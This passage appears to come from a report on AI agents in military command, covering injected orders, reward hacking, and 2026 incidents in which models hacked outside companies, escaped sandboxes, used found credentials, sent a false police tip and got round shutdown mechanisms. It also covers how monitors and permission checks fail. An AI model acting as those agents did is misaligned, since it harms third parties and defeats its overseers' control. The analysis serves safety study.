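It is also unclear how autonomously the vessel was operating. DefenseScoop's sources initially suggested that it was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), the BlackSea type later involved in the July collision, but the Navy declined to confirm this. A GARC can run autonomously or by remote control. The difference hardly matters for a command as simple as "engine on", but what the boat was carrying would matter. The Navy has since held its first live-fire training exercise with the GARC (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface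 vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

The best protection against a stray command is an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some separate condition holds. A switch on the towing hook could cut the ignition circuit whenever a line is attached. It would work equally well against a slip of the finger and a software error, because it blocks the command whatever its source. Requiring two commands, one to arm the engine and another to start it, is weaker. Operators who start engines all day may start pressing both keys in one motion, and a faulty program can send both messages. But an interlock can also block a command that is needed, such as starting the engine of a boat that is drifting towards rocks with a snagged towline.

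### Orders that outlive their purpose

A stale order was right when someone gave it but no longer is. Suppose the officer at the bridge sends a raiding party across the river and tells the patrol drone to treat every vehicle on the east road as hostile during the raid. The drone stores the order without an end time. Three hours later, the raid is over and a friendly supply convoy comes down the east road. Nobody has remembered to cancel the order, so the drone attacks the convoy.

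The officer meant to give that order, but only for the raid. It counts as unintended because nobody meant the drone to fire on a convoy afterwards. In the case of the drone that fired after the ceasefire, the officer had meant the order to stand until recalled and then tried to recall it, so the failure was in the recall.

Facts go out of date in the same way. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on software that recommends targets and plans to commanders, warns that outdated data can feed directly into decisions to use force, even where a person remains formally in charge. In the memo's example of how such software works, an analyst has chosen a target when new intelligence shows that it is about to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the forces already nearby. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the system produces a new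 estimate of civilian harm for the officers to weigh. If an agent instead applied the approval for the original strike to the new one, it would launch a strike that nobody had approved.

An expiry time limits how long an order can do damage after people forget it. With a two-hour limit, the drone would have stopped treating the east road as hostile before the convoy arrived. Expiry also helps when messages cannot get through. In the ceasefire case, the recall went out at 11:50 but never took effect, and the drone fired at 12:10. If its orders had needed renewal every half hour and had last been renewed at 11:30, its permission to fire would have lapsed at noon. A drone with a dead receiver cannot get renewals either, so its permission lapses without any message having to reach it.

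The officer has to choose how long an order should last. A short limit requires more messages and lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming the renewals, while a long one leaves more time for the order to become outdated. A time limit also tracks circumstances only roughly. If the raiding party finishes in one hour and drives home along the east road, a two-hour order is still in force. The officer could make the order end when the party reports that it is on its way back, but the drone must then receive and recognise the report.

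An agent also needs a rule for what to do when an order lapses. A drone might hold its fire and return to base, but an agent halfway through moving a damaged boat out of a shipping lane should probably finish.

### Forged orders

A forged order appears to come from someone entitled to give it. An enemy might send a false command over a radio network, and an agent that accepts it will carry it out as it would a real one. The damage is greater if the same forgery reaches a whole force.

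Authentication is the standard defence. In a common version, sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender's equipment calculates a short code from the key and the message, then attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Changing "hold fire" to "open fire" changes the correct code, and an enemy without the key has no practical way to calculate the new one.

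A recording of yesterday's order still carries a valid code, so the calculation should also include a serial number or the time, and the receiver should refuse anything old or repeated. The system fails if the enemy captures a radio containing the key. Even when the system is intact, a unit that has loaded the wrong key cannot give a real order. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked the codes for one of its identification systems for a similarly mundane reason.

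### Orders planted in what an agent reads

Agents built on language models have another weakness, which checks on the radio link do not prevent. Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so a spreadsheet does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A language model receives the officer's order, a scout's report and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the report or the web page as an instruction. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness indirect prompt injection.

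In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone attributes the problem to the blurring of data and instructions. Security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by Willison (2025), argue that a language model has no mechanism for marking which text has authority. Developers can train a model to give its user more weight than the other text it reads, which makes it less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule that out.

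How often planted instructions work varies widely with the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. In one example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

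The competition made the attackers' job easier than usual, because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound applies only to attackers of similar skill.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, gives a higher average, partly because it includes some older and smaller models. A language model acting as judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler rule-based check flagged 15.4%. The attacks also interfered with the agents' proper work, so an agent that ignores a planted order may still do worse at the task its user gave it. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack, by the judge's count.

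Some newer models resist attacks far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company has since replaced, reports a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try against Fable 5.1 and 1.0% with fifteen. Among other companies' models, fifteen tries succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant and between 24% and 53% of the time against most.

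The choice of attacks affects these scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 after fifteen tries on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, though the test conditions had also changed. How the text arrives matters too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found few failures when an attack came directly through chat but more when it came through tools and outside content. Reports and web pages reach a working agent by the second route.

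Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 tries at each of them. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of its tries. Software that screens incoming text for planted instructions cut this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the screening. For a weapon, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds matters more than the percentage of successful tries, because one success may be enough to cause harm.

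To prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 for hacking, Anthropic uses a filter that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without screening, the attacker succeeded only against Opus 4.8, so the filter had sent much of the work to a model more vulnerable to planted instructions. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and never followed the planted instruction. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts its failure rate below about 0.1%, but only against attacks like those in the test.

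A low success rate per try is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each independent try works with probability *q*, at least one of *n* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 63%. Real tries are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist it again, but an attacker can change the wording.

Willison (2026) likewise cautions that 6,000 failed attempts in one test do not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated method, and advises against using these systems where a planted instruction could do irreversible damage. Firing a weapon is clearly such a case. The tests used civilian tasks such as email and coding, so they cannot establish a failure rate for a military agent, which may face more skilled enemies but may also be allowed to read much less.

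Safeguards can stop a planted instruction before the agent reads it or after the agent has decided what to do. Anthropic screens incoming text and uses a separate check to block dangerous actions. In its browser tests, planted instructions succeeded in 2.64% of tries against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and in none with both. Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, so new ones might succeed more often. Giving the agent fewer powers is more reliable. For example, an agent that summarises scouts' reports cannot fire a weapon it has no connection to, whatever it reads.

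### Genuine orders that the agent misreads

An order can be deliberate, current and authentic, and still lead to the wrong action. Freestone argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines because its words often have several meanings and speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. In a programming language, by contrast, each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to supply everything the computer needs.

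Military orders use fixed formats, phonetic alphabets and standard vocabulary to reduce misunderstanding, but they still rely on a shared background. An officer rarely needs to tell soldiers to avoid unnecessary casualties, for example. An agent has that background only if its training or instructions contain it.

Much of the danger arises when the agent translates a sentence into commands for another machine. In one of Freestone's examples, a user asks for a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". It is unclear which Wednesday the user means, or how far from seven is acceptable, but a booking form needs one date and one flight. The completed form no longer shows the uncertainty, although nobody has resolved it. A drone's controls also need exact values, and a short order leaves most of them unspecified.

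| What the order leaves open | Some readings of "keep the bridge clear" |
|---|---|
| Target | Enemy vehicles; all vehicles; all vehicles and people on foot |
| Area | The bridge itself; the bridge and its approach roads; the river underneath as well |
| Time | Until the present attack ends; until nightfall; until someone cancels the order |
| Permitted force | Report only; warn by loudspeaker; fire warning shots; fire to destroy |

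Those readings combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 ways, and the officer meant one of them. Most are unlikely, and a good agent will guess well. But if it chose correctly 95% of the time on each of the four points, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole order right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

A structured order has a separate field for each point: stop enemy military vehicles, on the bridge itself, until noon, with warning shots only. This removes most of the 108 readings, but the agent must still decide whether a stolen farm truck full of enemy soldiers is a military vehicle. Freestone accepts that structure helps but does not solve the problem, and notes that it loses the ease of use that made language models attractive. Armed forces have tried to develop a battle management language, an unambiguous code for orders, but Freestone finds that none yet works for both people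 and machines.

People misread orders too, and Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as disasters that followed from vague ones. Freestone still holds machines to a higher standard because people have natural defences against deception, and because fear of punishment and loss of face help keep their communication honest. Freestone therefore advises the Australian Army to limit these agents to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, and to keep them out of battlefield decisions.

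That advice rests on the claim that language will not improve even as models do. This seems partly right, because even a very intelligent model cannot recover a fact that is missing from both the order and its context. But a better model can notice that something is missing and ask, as a good junior officer would. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent lacks the time or the radio link to ask.

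Radio operators guard against mishearing with read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message. But if a drone repeats "keep the bridge clear", the officer learns only that it received the words. Freestone recommends the back-brief, in which the receiver restates the order in its own words. If the drone answered "Stop all vehicles, including ambulances, with warning shots until further notice", the officer would notice the mistake at once. If back-briefs exposed nine out of ten misreadings, the 19% failure rate in the example would fall to about 2%. Back-briefs take time, so the officer should ask for one when giving the order and not during an attack run.

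A back-brief should also cover what the machine will do in its current settings. According to Hawley, the crews in the Patriot shootdown near Karbala understood the order to ready their launchers, but in automatic mode a launcher that became ready would also fire. Repeating the officer's words would not have revealed this, but saying "the first launcher to become ready will fire" would have.

### Why authentication cannot catch a misreading

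Authentication checks who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the agent receiving it understands it. Suppose an army's drones receive 1,000 genuine orders and 10 forged ones, and misread 20 of the genuine ones. A perfect authentication system would reject all 10 forgeries but accept the 20 misread orders, because the right officer sent each one and nobody altered it. A stronger code or a longer key would not prevent these errors, because the drones misread the orders after they pass the check.

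An order that an operator sends by accident from an authorised console also carries a valid code, and so does a real but outdated order that the agent received hours ago and still has in its memory. Planted instructions can get through inside a genuine message. If a scout forwards a document found at the roadside, the code proves that the scout sent the document, but not who wrote its text.

Read-back covers some of these gaps, but an agent may read a planted instruction after the officer has approved its plan. In the competition, many successful attacks left no trace in the agent's final answer, so an officer should not rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do. A separate, simple program could display the target, area, time and force settings that the drone's weapon has received. If those settings list ambulances as targets, the officer can see the error even if the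 agent's summary omits it.

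## How agents go beyond the task they were given

An agent can understand its order, have working sensors, and still do something nobody wanted in order to finish its task. Suppose an officer tells a patrol drone to photograph every vehicle that crosses a bridge before dusk, but fog covers the river. The drone could report that it can no longer see the bridge. Instead, it finds a password in a shared maintenance file and uses it to log in to the town's traffic cameras. The officer did not order this, and nobody had thought to forbid it.

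The drone has no broken part. It correctly detected that fog was blocking its view, and it correctly understood that the officer wanted photographs. The problem is a step the drone added when the expected method stopped working. That step is an unintended directive, like the attack on the radio mast, but a clearer order might not have prevented it. A back-brief would not have prevented it either. There was no fog yet at noon, so the drone would have described the photographs accurately without mentioning the traffic cameras.

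### Why training can favour a workaround

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a scoring program rewards the successes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the program checks only the result, the agent can earn as much reward by taking an improper shortcut as by doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

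Suppose a training task can no longer be completed by proper means, but a workaround succeeds one time in five. Success earns one point, and stopping to report the problem earns nothing. The workaround earns 0.2 points on average, so training favours it. If the scorer catches one attempt in ten and deducts a point, the average falls to 0.1, which is still more than stopping earns. For training to favour an honest report, the report must earn more than 0.1 points, or the scorer must catch more workarounds or penalise them more heavily.

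Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes training tasks in which the model meets a legitimate obstacle and earns a reward only by accepting failure. The company left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Claude Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them, which was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions, much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. On its scale of biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

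In another experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. The variant attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that training can produce this behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined, but the rate did not rise during training. The company could not identify a single root cause.

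### The break-ins of 2026

Four incidents at Anthropic began as capture-the-flag exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which computers it could attack. In fact, a configuration error had left the model connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the error came from a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

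Mythos 5 did the most extensive damage. It published malicious code in a public software library that programmers use worldwide, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. One firm leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The library removed the code within an hour.

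An agent that can't find its assigned target may act against a real one instead. An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret text it was looking for on the practice machine, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. In one run, it downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account.

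The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times during the run, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for giving up. It also broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

Anthropic notified the affected parties. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case of similar severity. It also added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries, and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate.

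In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that the company had meant to seal. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were taking cybersecurity tests when they exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI calls the actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. It has since tightened network protections and increased monitoring, and it says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

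Meta and Google have also confirmed cases of their AI models hacking other companies. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers Google's.

### A false tip to the police

Agents also overstep in much more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases in which Claude ran commands on a poorly protected server, submitted a sensitive form, got around limits on its browsing tool, or reached data that required payment or a key. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

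On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking a test that asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description, although the site had not published a description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

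The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it, though the police described the delay as two months and called it unacceptable. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, and said it was changing its training.

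Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", its word for working around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip does not fit that description well, because nothing was blocking the model. Its task was vague and its list of prohibitions was incomplete. Training a model to stop at restrictions would therefore not necessarily prevent such a case.

### Neither the open connection nor the reasoning is enough

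In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures. A connection that should have been closed was open, and the models appeared to think that everything beyond it was part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew much of that explanation because it had relied on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

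The open connection contributed to the four incidents, which Anthropic believes would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. But an open connection does not by itself make a model misbehave. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and stayed within bounds in the other 34, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Agents can also misbehave without being given an open connection, as OpenAI's agents did when they made their own way out.

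The models' reasoning was clearly biased. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model plainly identified the systems as real at about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet, but kept interpreting what it found as part of an elaborate simulation.

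Anthropic tested whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack by editing what the model had seen and restarting it from saved points. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet ended that line of attack, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

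Opus 4.7 is an even clearer counterexample, because it recognised that the company was real and attacked anyway, assuming that the company had agreed to take part. Its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time, though often only by reading pages. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old left the figure at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

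Other replays suggest that the models kept going partly because they had no good way to stop. When researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Reminders of the permitted targets also helped, but their effect weakened within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

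These experiments are limited because another model simulated the outside world in many of the replays, a third model judged the results, and the replays restarted a run that was already going wrong. Even so, they support a combined explanation better than either explanation alone. Under that explanation, an unfinished task gave the model a reason to look further, biased reasoning or an assumed permission removed its objection to doing so, and the open connection let the effects reach strangers.

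### The three questions applied

The Anthropic break-ins involved system faults. The connection should have been closed, and in the Opus 4.6 case, the command that should have let the model give up was faulty. The break-ins also involved unintended directives, because nobody meant for the models to attack outside companies.

The models' own misjudgements are harder to classify. "This internet is a simulation" is a false statement, which would make it a system fault, while "This company is part of the exercise" amounts to a permission that nobody gave, which makes it an unintended directive. For Mythos 5, the classification depends on whether the model's stated belief was genuine. When researchers said the operators would not read its answers, 27% of them included an admission of possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that the stated belief does not fully explain the model's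 behaviour, but Anthropic considers its evidence for this weak.

None of the four incidents clearly involved loss of control, because nobody was trying to stop the models. Anthropic found the break-ins afterwards by searching its records, and the Mythos 5 run timed out. The police tip is similar. An agent that nobody watches can do all its harm before anyone tries to stop it. OpenAI's agents did defeat a control by escaping the isolated test environment, but that is different from resisting an attempt to shut them down.

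In the four break-ins, the models went too far in doing what they had been told to do. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. People often describe such incidents as an AI pursuing its own ends, but that description better fits what Anthropic calls "agentic misalignment", in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

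### How often agents overstep

Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured how far agents go beyond the tasks they are given. They turned US court records of real crimes into instructions for a computer agent, and had a specially trained model play a persistent criminal user. Eight models served as agents, working with simulated email, databases and other services. A judging model scored each run in which the agent did not refuse, from 0 to 100, for how far the agent's actions exceeded the request. It compared every other run with a reference case set at 50, in which a user asked for a secure way to transfer money and the agent built an entire cryptocurrency payment system instead of using an existing service.

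The share of runs that scored above 60 was 51% for GLM-4.5 and 41% for MiMo-v2-Flash, both built with agent work in mind. It was 23% for Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model of comparable size, and 17% and 9% for two much smaller Qwen models. Size alone does not explain these differences, and training for agent work may increase the tendency to add things. An agent's surroundings also affect its score. When Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 realistic workplace files and company applications, its average score on 30 tasks rose from 29.6 to 55.2.

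The results are weaker evidence of how agents behave on legitimate tasks, because every task was a criminal request and a criminal may welcome extra help. The score measures additions of any kind, so an agent can score highly without crossing a boundary that its user cares about. The scores also exclude refusals, so they cover only what agents do once they have agreed to help.

Tests of Claude models bear more directly on how agents respond to obstacles. Anthropic's September assessment provides two sets of figures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) provides a third, on how often models used files or credentials from outside a sandbox (an isolated environment) that the testers had deliberately weakened.

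| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | A severely harmful action | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Coding tasks that are impossible inside the sandbox | An attempt to cross the boundary | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Use of outside files or credentials | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

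The newer models do much better on all three tests, but a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking exercises. In those exercises, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 31% and 33% are hard to interpret for that reason, and because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 may be too low, since the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

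Even a 3.1% rate matters for an agent that often meets obstacles. If each occasion were independent, the agent would have about a 47% chance of overstepping at least once in twenty obstacles (1 − 0.969²⁰).

### What carries over to military agents

None of these agents was a weapon, so the percentages should not be applied to weapons. The break-ins happened in exercises where a model was told to hack and its safeguards were off. A drone that can only fly, look, warn and fire also has far fewer ways to improvise than a language model with a computer and an internet connection. The closest military equivalent is an agent that works on an army's own networks. US Army Cyber Command already runs such agents.

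The reasons agents overstep apply to military use better than the measured rates do. Obstacles are normal in war, and the enemy creates many of them on purpose. An enemy who knows that a drone will look for another route can block the permitted one and leave open a route across a neutral border. If a language model directs the drone on a long patrol, the limits an officer set at dawn may also have less influence by the afternoon, after hundreds of further steps.

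Confusion between real and simulated surroundings could be worse in military use. Anthropic suspects that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Armed forces will also have to train weapons largely in simulators and exercises, since they cannot practise on real enemies. A designer could give a drone a physical switch for live and exercise modes, which would be more reliable than letting the drone infer which mode it is in. It would be safer still to train the drone to respect the same limits in both modes.

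Armed forces want some persistence from agents. An officer who finds a bridge down is supposed to look for a ford, and a drone that turned back at the first obstacle would be useless against an enemy with a jammer. An agent can find another way to do its task, such as flying lower to get under fog, as long as it doesn't take authority it lacks, for example by using someone else's password.

### What limits on permissions can and cannot do

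Not connecting an agent to a system protects against workarounds as well as planted instructions. If the drone has no link to the town's network, it cannot log in to the traffic cameras, no matter how it reasons about the fog.

It is usually safer to list what an agent may do than what it may not. The instructions for the police-site test listed five kinds of forbidden action but omitted the kind that produced the false tip. If the browser had allowed the agent only to read pages, it would have blocked the tip even though nobody had foreseen it. But this approach also blocks useful actions that nobody listed, which would have limited a test meant to find out what tasks a model could perform on a page.

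Limits on permissions can fail in several ways. An agent may find and use someone else's login details, as Mythos 5 did during the exercise to reach the internet. Tying each login to a particular machine makes a password less useful to an agent that finds it. The software that enforces a limit may also have a flaw, and OpenAI's agents found one that was previously unknown. Engineers can add a second barrier, but it should run on different software.

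A more basic difficulty is that a weapon needs dangerous permissions to do its job. The bridge drone has to be able to fire, so it can also fire at a friendly radio mast. Limiting where the drone can fire or how many shots it has reduces the possible damage but does not improve its choice of targets.

Some developers use a more flexible limit, a separate model that approves or denies each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic tested the one in its coding product against records of three break-ins. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. If an attack needed five steps and the check assessed each independently, the attack would get through about 0.5% of the time at a 66% denial rate and about 70% of the time at 7%. In practice the steps are related, and Mythos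 5 often responded to a denial by trying a similar action.

Such a check can also repeat the agent's mistake. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, because it treated the model's claim that the internet was simulated as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A check on a drone should therefore examine where the weapon is pointing without being given the drone's explanation.

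An agent also needs to be allowed to fail at its task. If a drone is not penalized for reporting that fog blocks its view of the bridge and then waiting, it has less reason to look for passwords. The officer must then accept that some vehicles will cross without being photographed.

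## How people lose the ability to correct or stop an agent

A person who stops an agent early can prevent most of the harm from a faulty camera, a misread order or a reckless workaround. To do that, the person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command to the agent, and the agent has to obey. People lose control when one of those steps fails or takes too long.

### What counts as loss of control

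Expert definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether the loss must be permanent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is concerned with people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). That includes a loss lasting only ten minutes. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is stricter. The 2025 edition required general-purpose systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

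*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines loss of control by its outcome, as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

The drone that did not return when recalled before the ceasefire shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose that half an hour after firing on the truck, it runs low on power and lands, and a soldier disconnects its battery.

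| Definition | Condition for loss of control | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes, while it ignores the recall |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | There is no clear path to regaining control | No, because it has to land soon |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, because a soldier can disconnect it |
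| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator cannot prevent, contain or reverse the results | Yes, because nobody can undo the attack |

All four definitions concern general-purpose AI, so they would apply to the drone only if a general-purpose model directed it. The stricter definitions suit people who plan for national emergencies, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because it limits the most urgent measures to catastrophic cases. A commander needs one of the broader definitions, because a weapon can kill the wrong people long before it runs out of power.

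Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A *strict* loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. According to Apollo Research's summary of the study, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the team drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and compared them by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm.

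Stix and colleagues separate a deviation from a bounded loss using an economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events, though they say their boundaries are not exact. The threshold works better for a power cut than for a weapon. A drone that wrongly kills a dozen people at a bridge might do little economic damage and count as a deviation, even if the victims were a neighbouring country's soldiers and their deaths could start a war. A military version would need separate thresholds for deaths and escalation.

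### Passive and active loss

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight of an agent, even though it does not resist them. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that know they should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily for income, for keeping a service running or for the reputation of the people who chose it. An organisation may also relax its safety limits after a period without incidents that was only due to luck. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty days without an incident are still consistent with a 10% chance of an incident each day.

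An officer supervising a drone loses control when they could no longer work out what it is doing in time to stop it. Looking away from the screen is not enough by itself. Suppose the officer at the bridge has watched the drone for months without seeing a mistake and now does paperwork during patrols. When an alarm sounds, the officer needs two minutes to work out what the drone is doing, but an attack run takes forty seconds. Even with a working stop button within reach, the officer will press it too late to prevent the attack.

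In active loss of control, the agent works against people's attempts to correct or stop it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include systems that do this unintentionally. For example, a drone that fills its only radio channel with video could block its own recall. They also cite evidence of more purposeful behaviour, in which AI systems got around shutdown mechanisms to continue a task or changed their behaviour when they detected a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that today's systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It adds that people could also deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

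When people stop overseeing an agent (passive loss of control), they can fail to notice that it resists correction (active loss of control). If they haven't tried to correct it for six months, for example, they don't know whether it would accept a correction.

### How each part of the control loop can fail

A control loop is the cycle in which a controller gives commands, observes the result and corrects it. Barrett and colleagues analyse this loop with STAMP, safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, and STPA, the hazard analysis method based on it. An analyst using STPA lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, identifies unsafe commands and works back to their causes.

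A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it when it is needed, someone gives it when it is not, it comes at the wrong time, or it stays in force for too long or not long enough. For example, the officer might never send the bridge drone a recall order, might send it while the drone is holding off a real attack, might send it after the ceasefire has begun, or might cancel it before the drone is home.

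Barrett and colleagues apply the method to an invented case. An intelligence agency obtains legal access to the group chats of terrorism suspects and has an AI agent flag any conversation in which people plan a bombing. The hazard is that nobody identifies a bomb plot. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can change the terms the agent looks for, update its software or take it out of service.

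Even when an agent would obey a correction, its controllers may give the wrong one or none at all. They may not know what good monitoring looks like, and so choose monitoring terms that are too broad or too narrow. They may also miscalculate the agent's error rate from the samples, or keep relying on its output after seeing it make mistakes.

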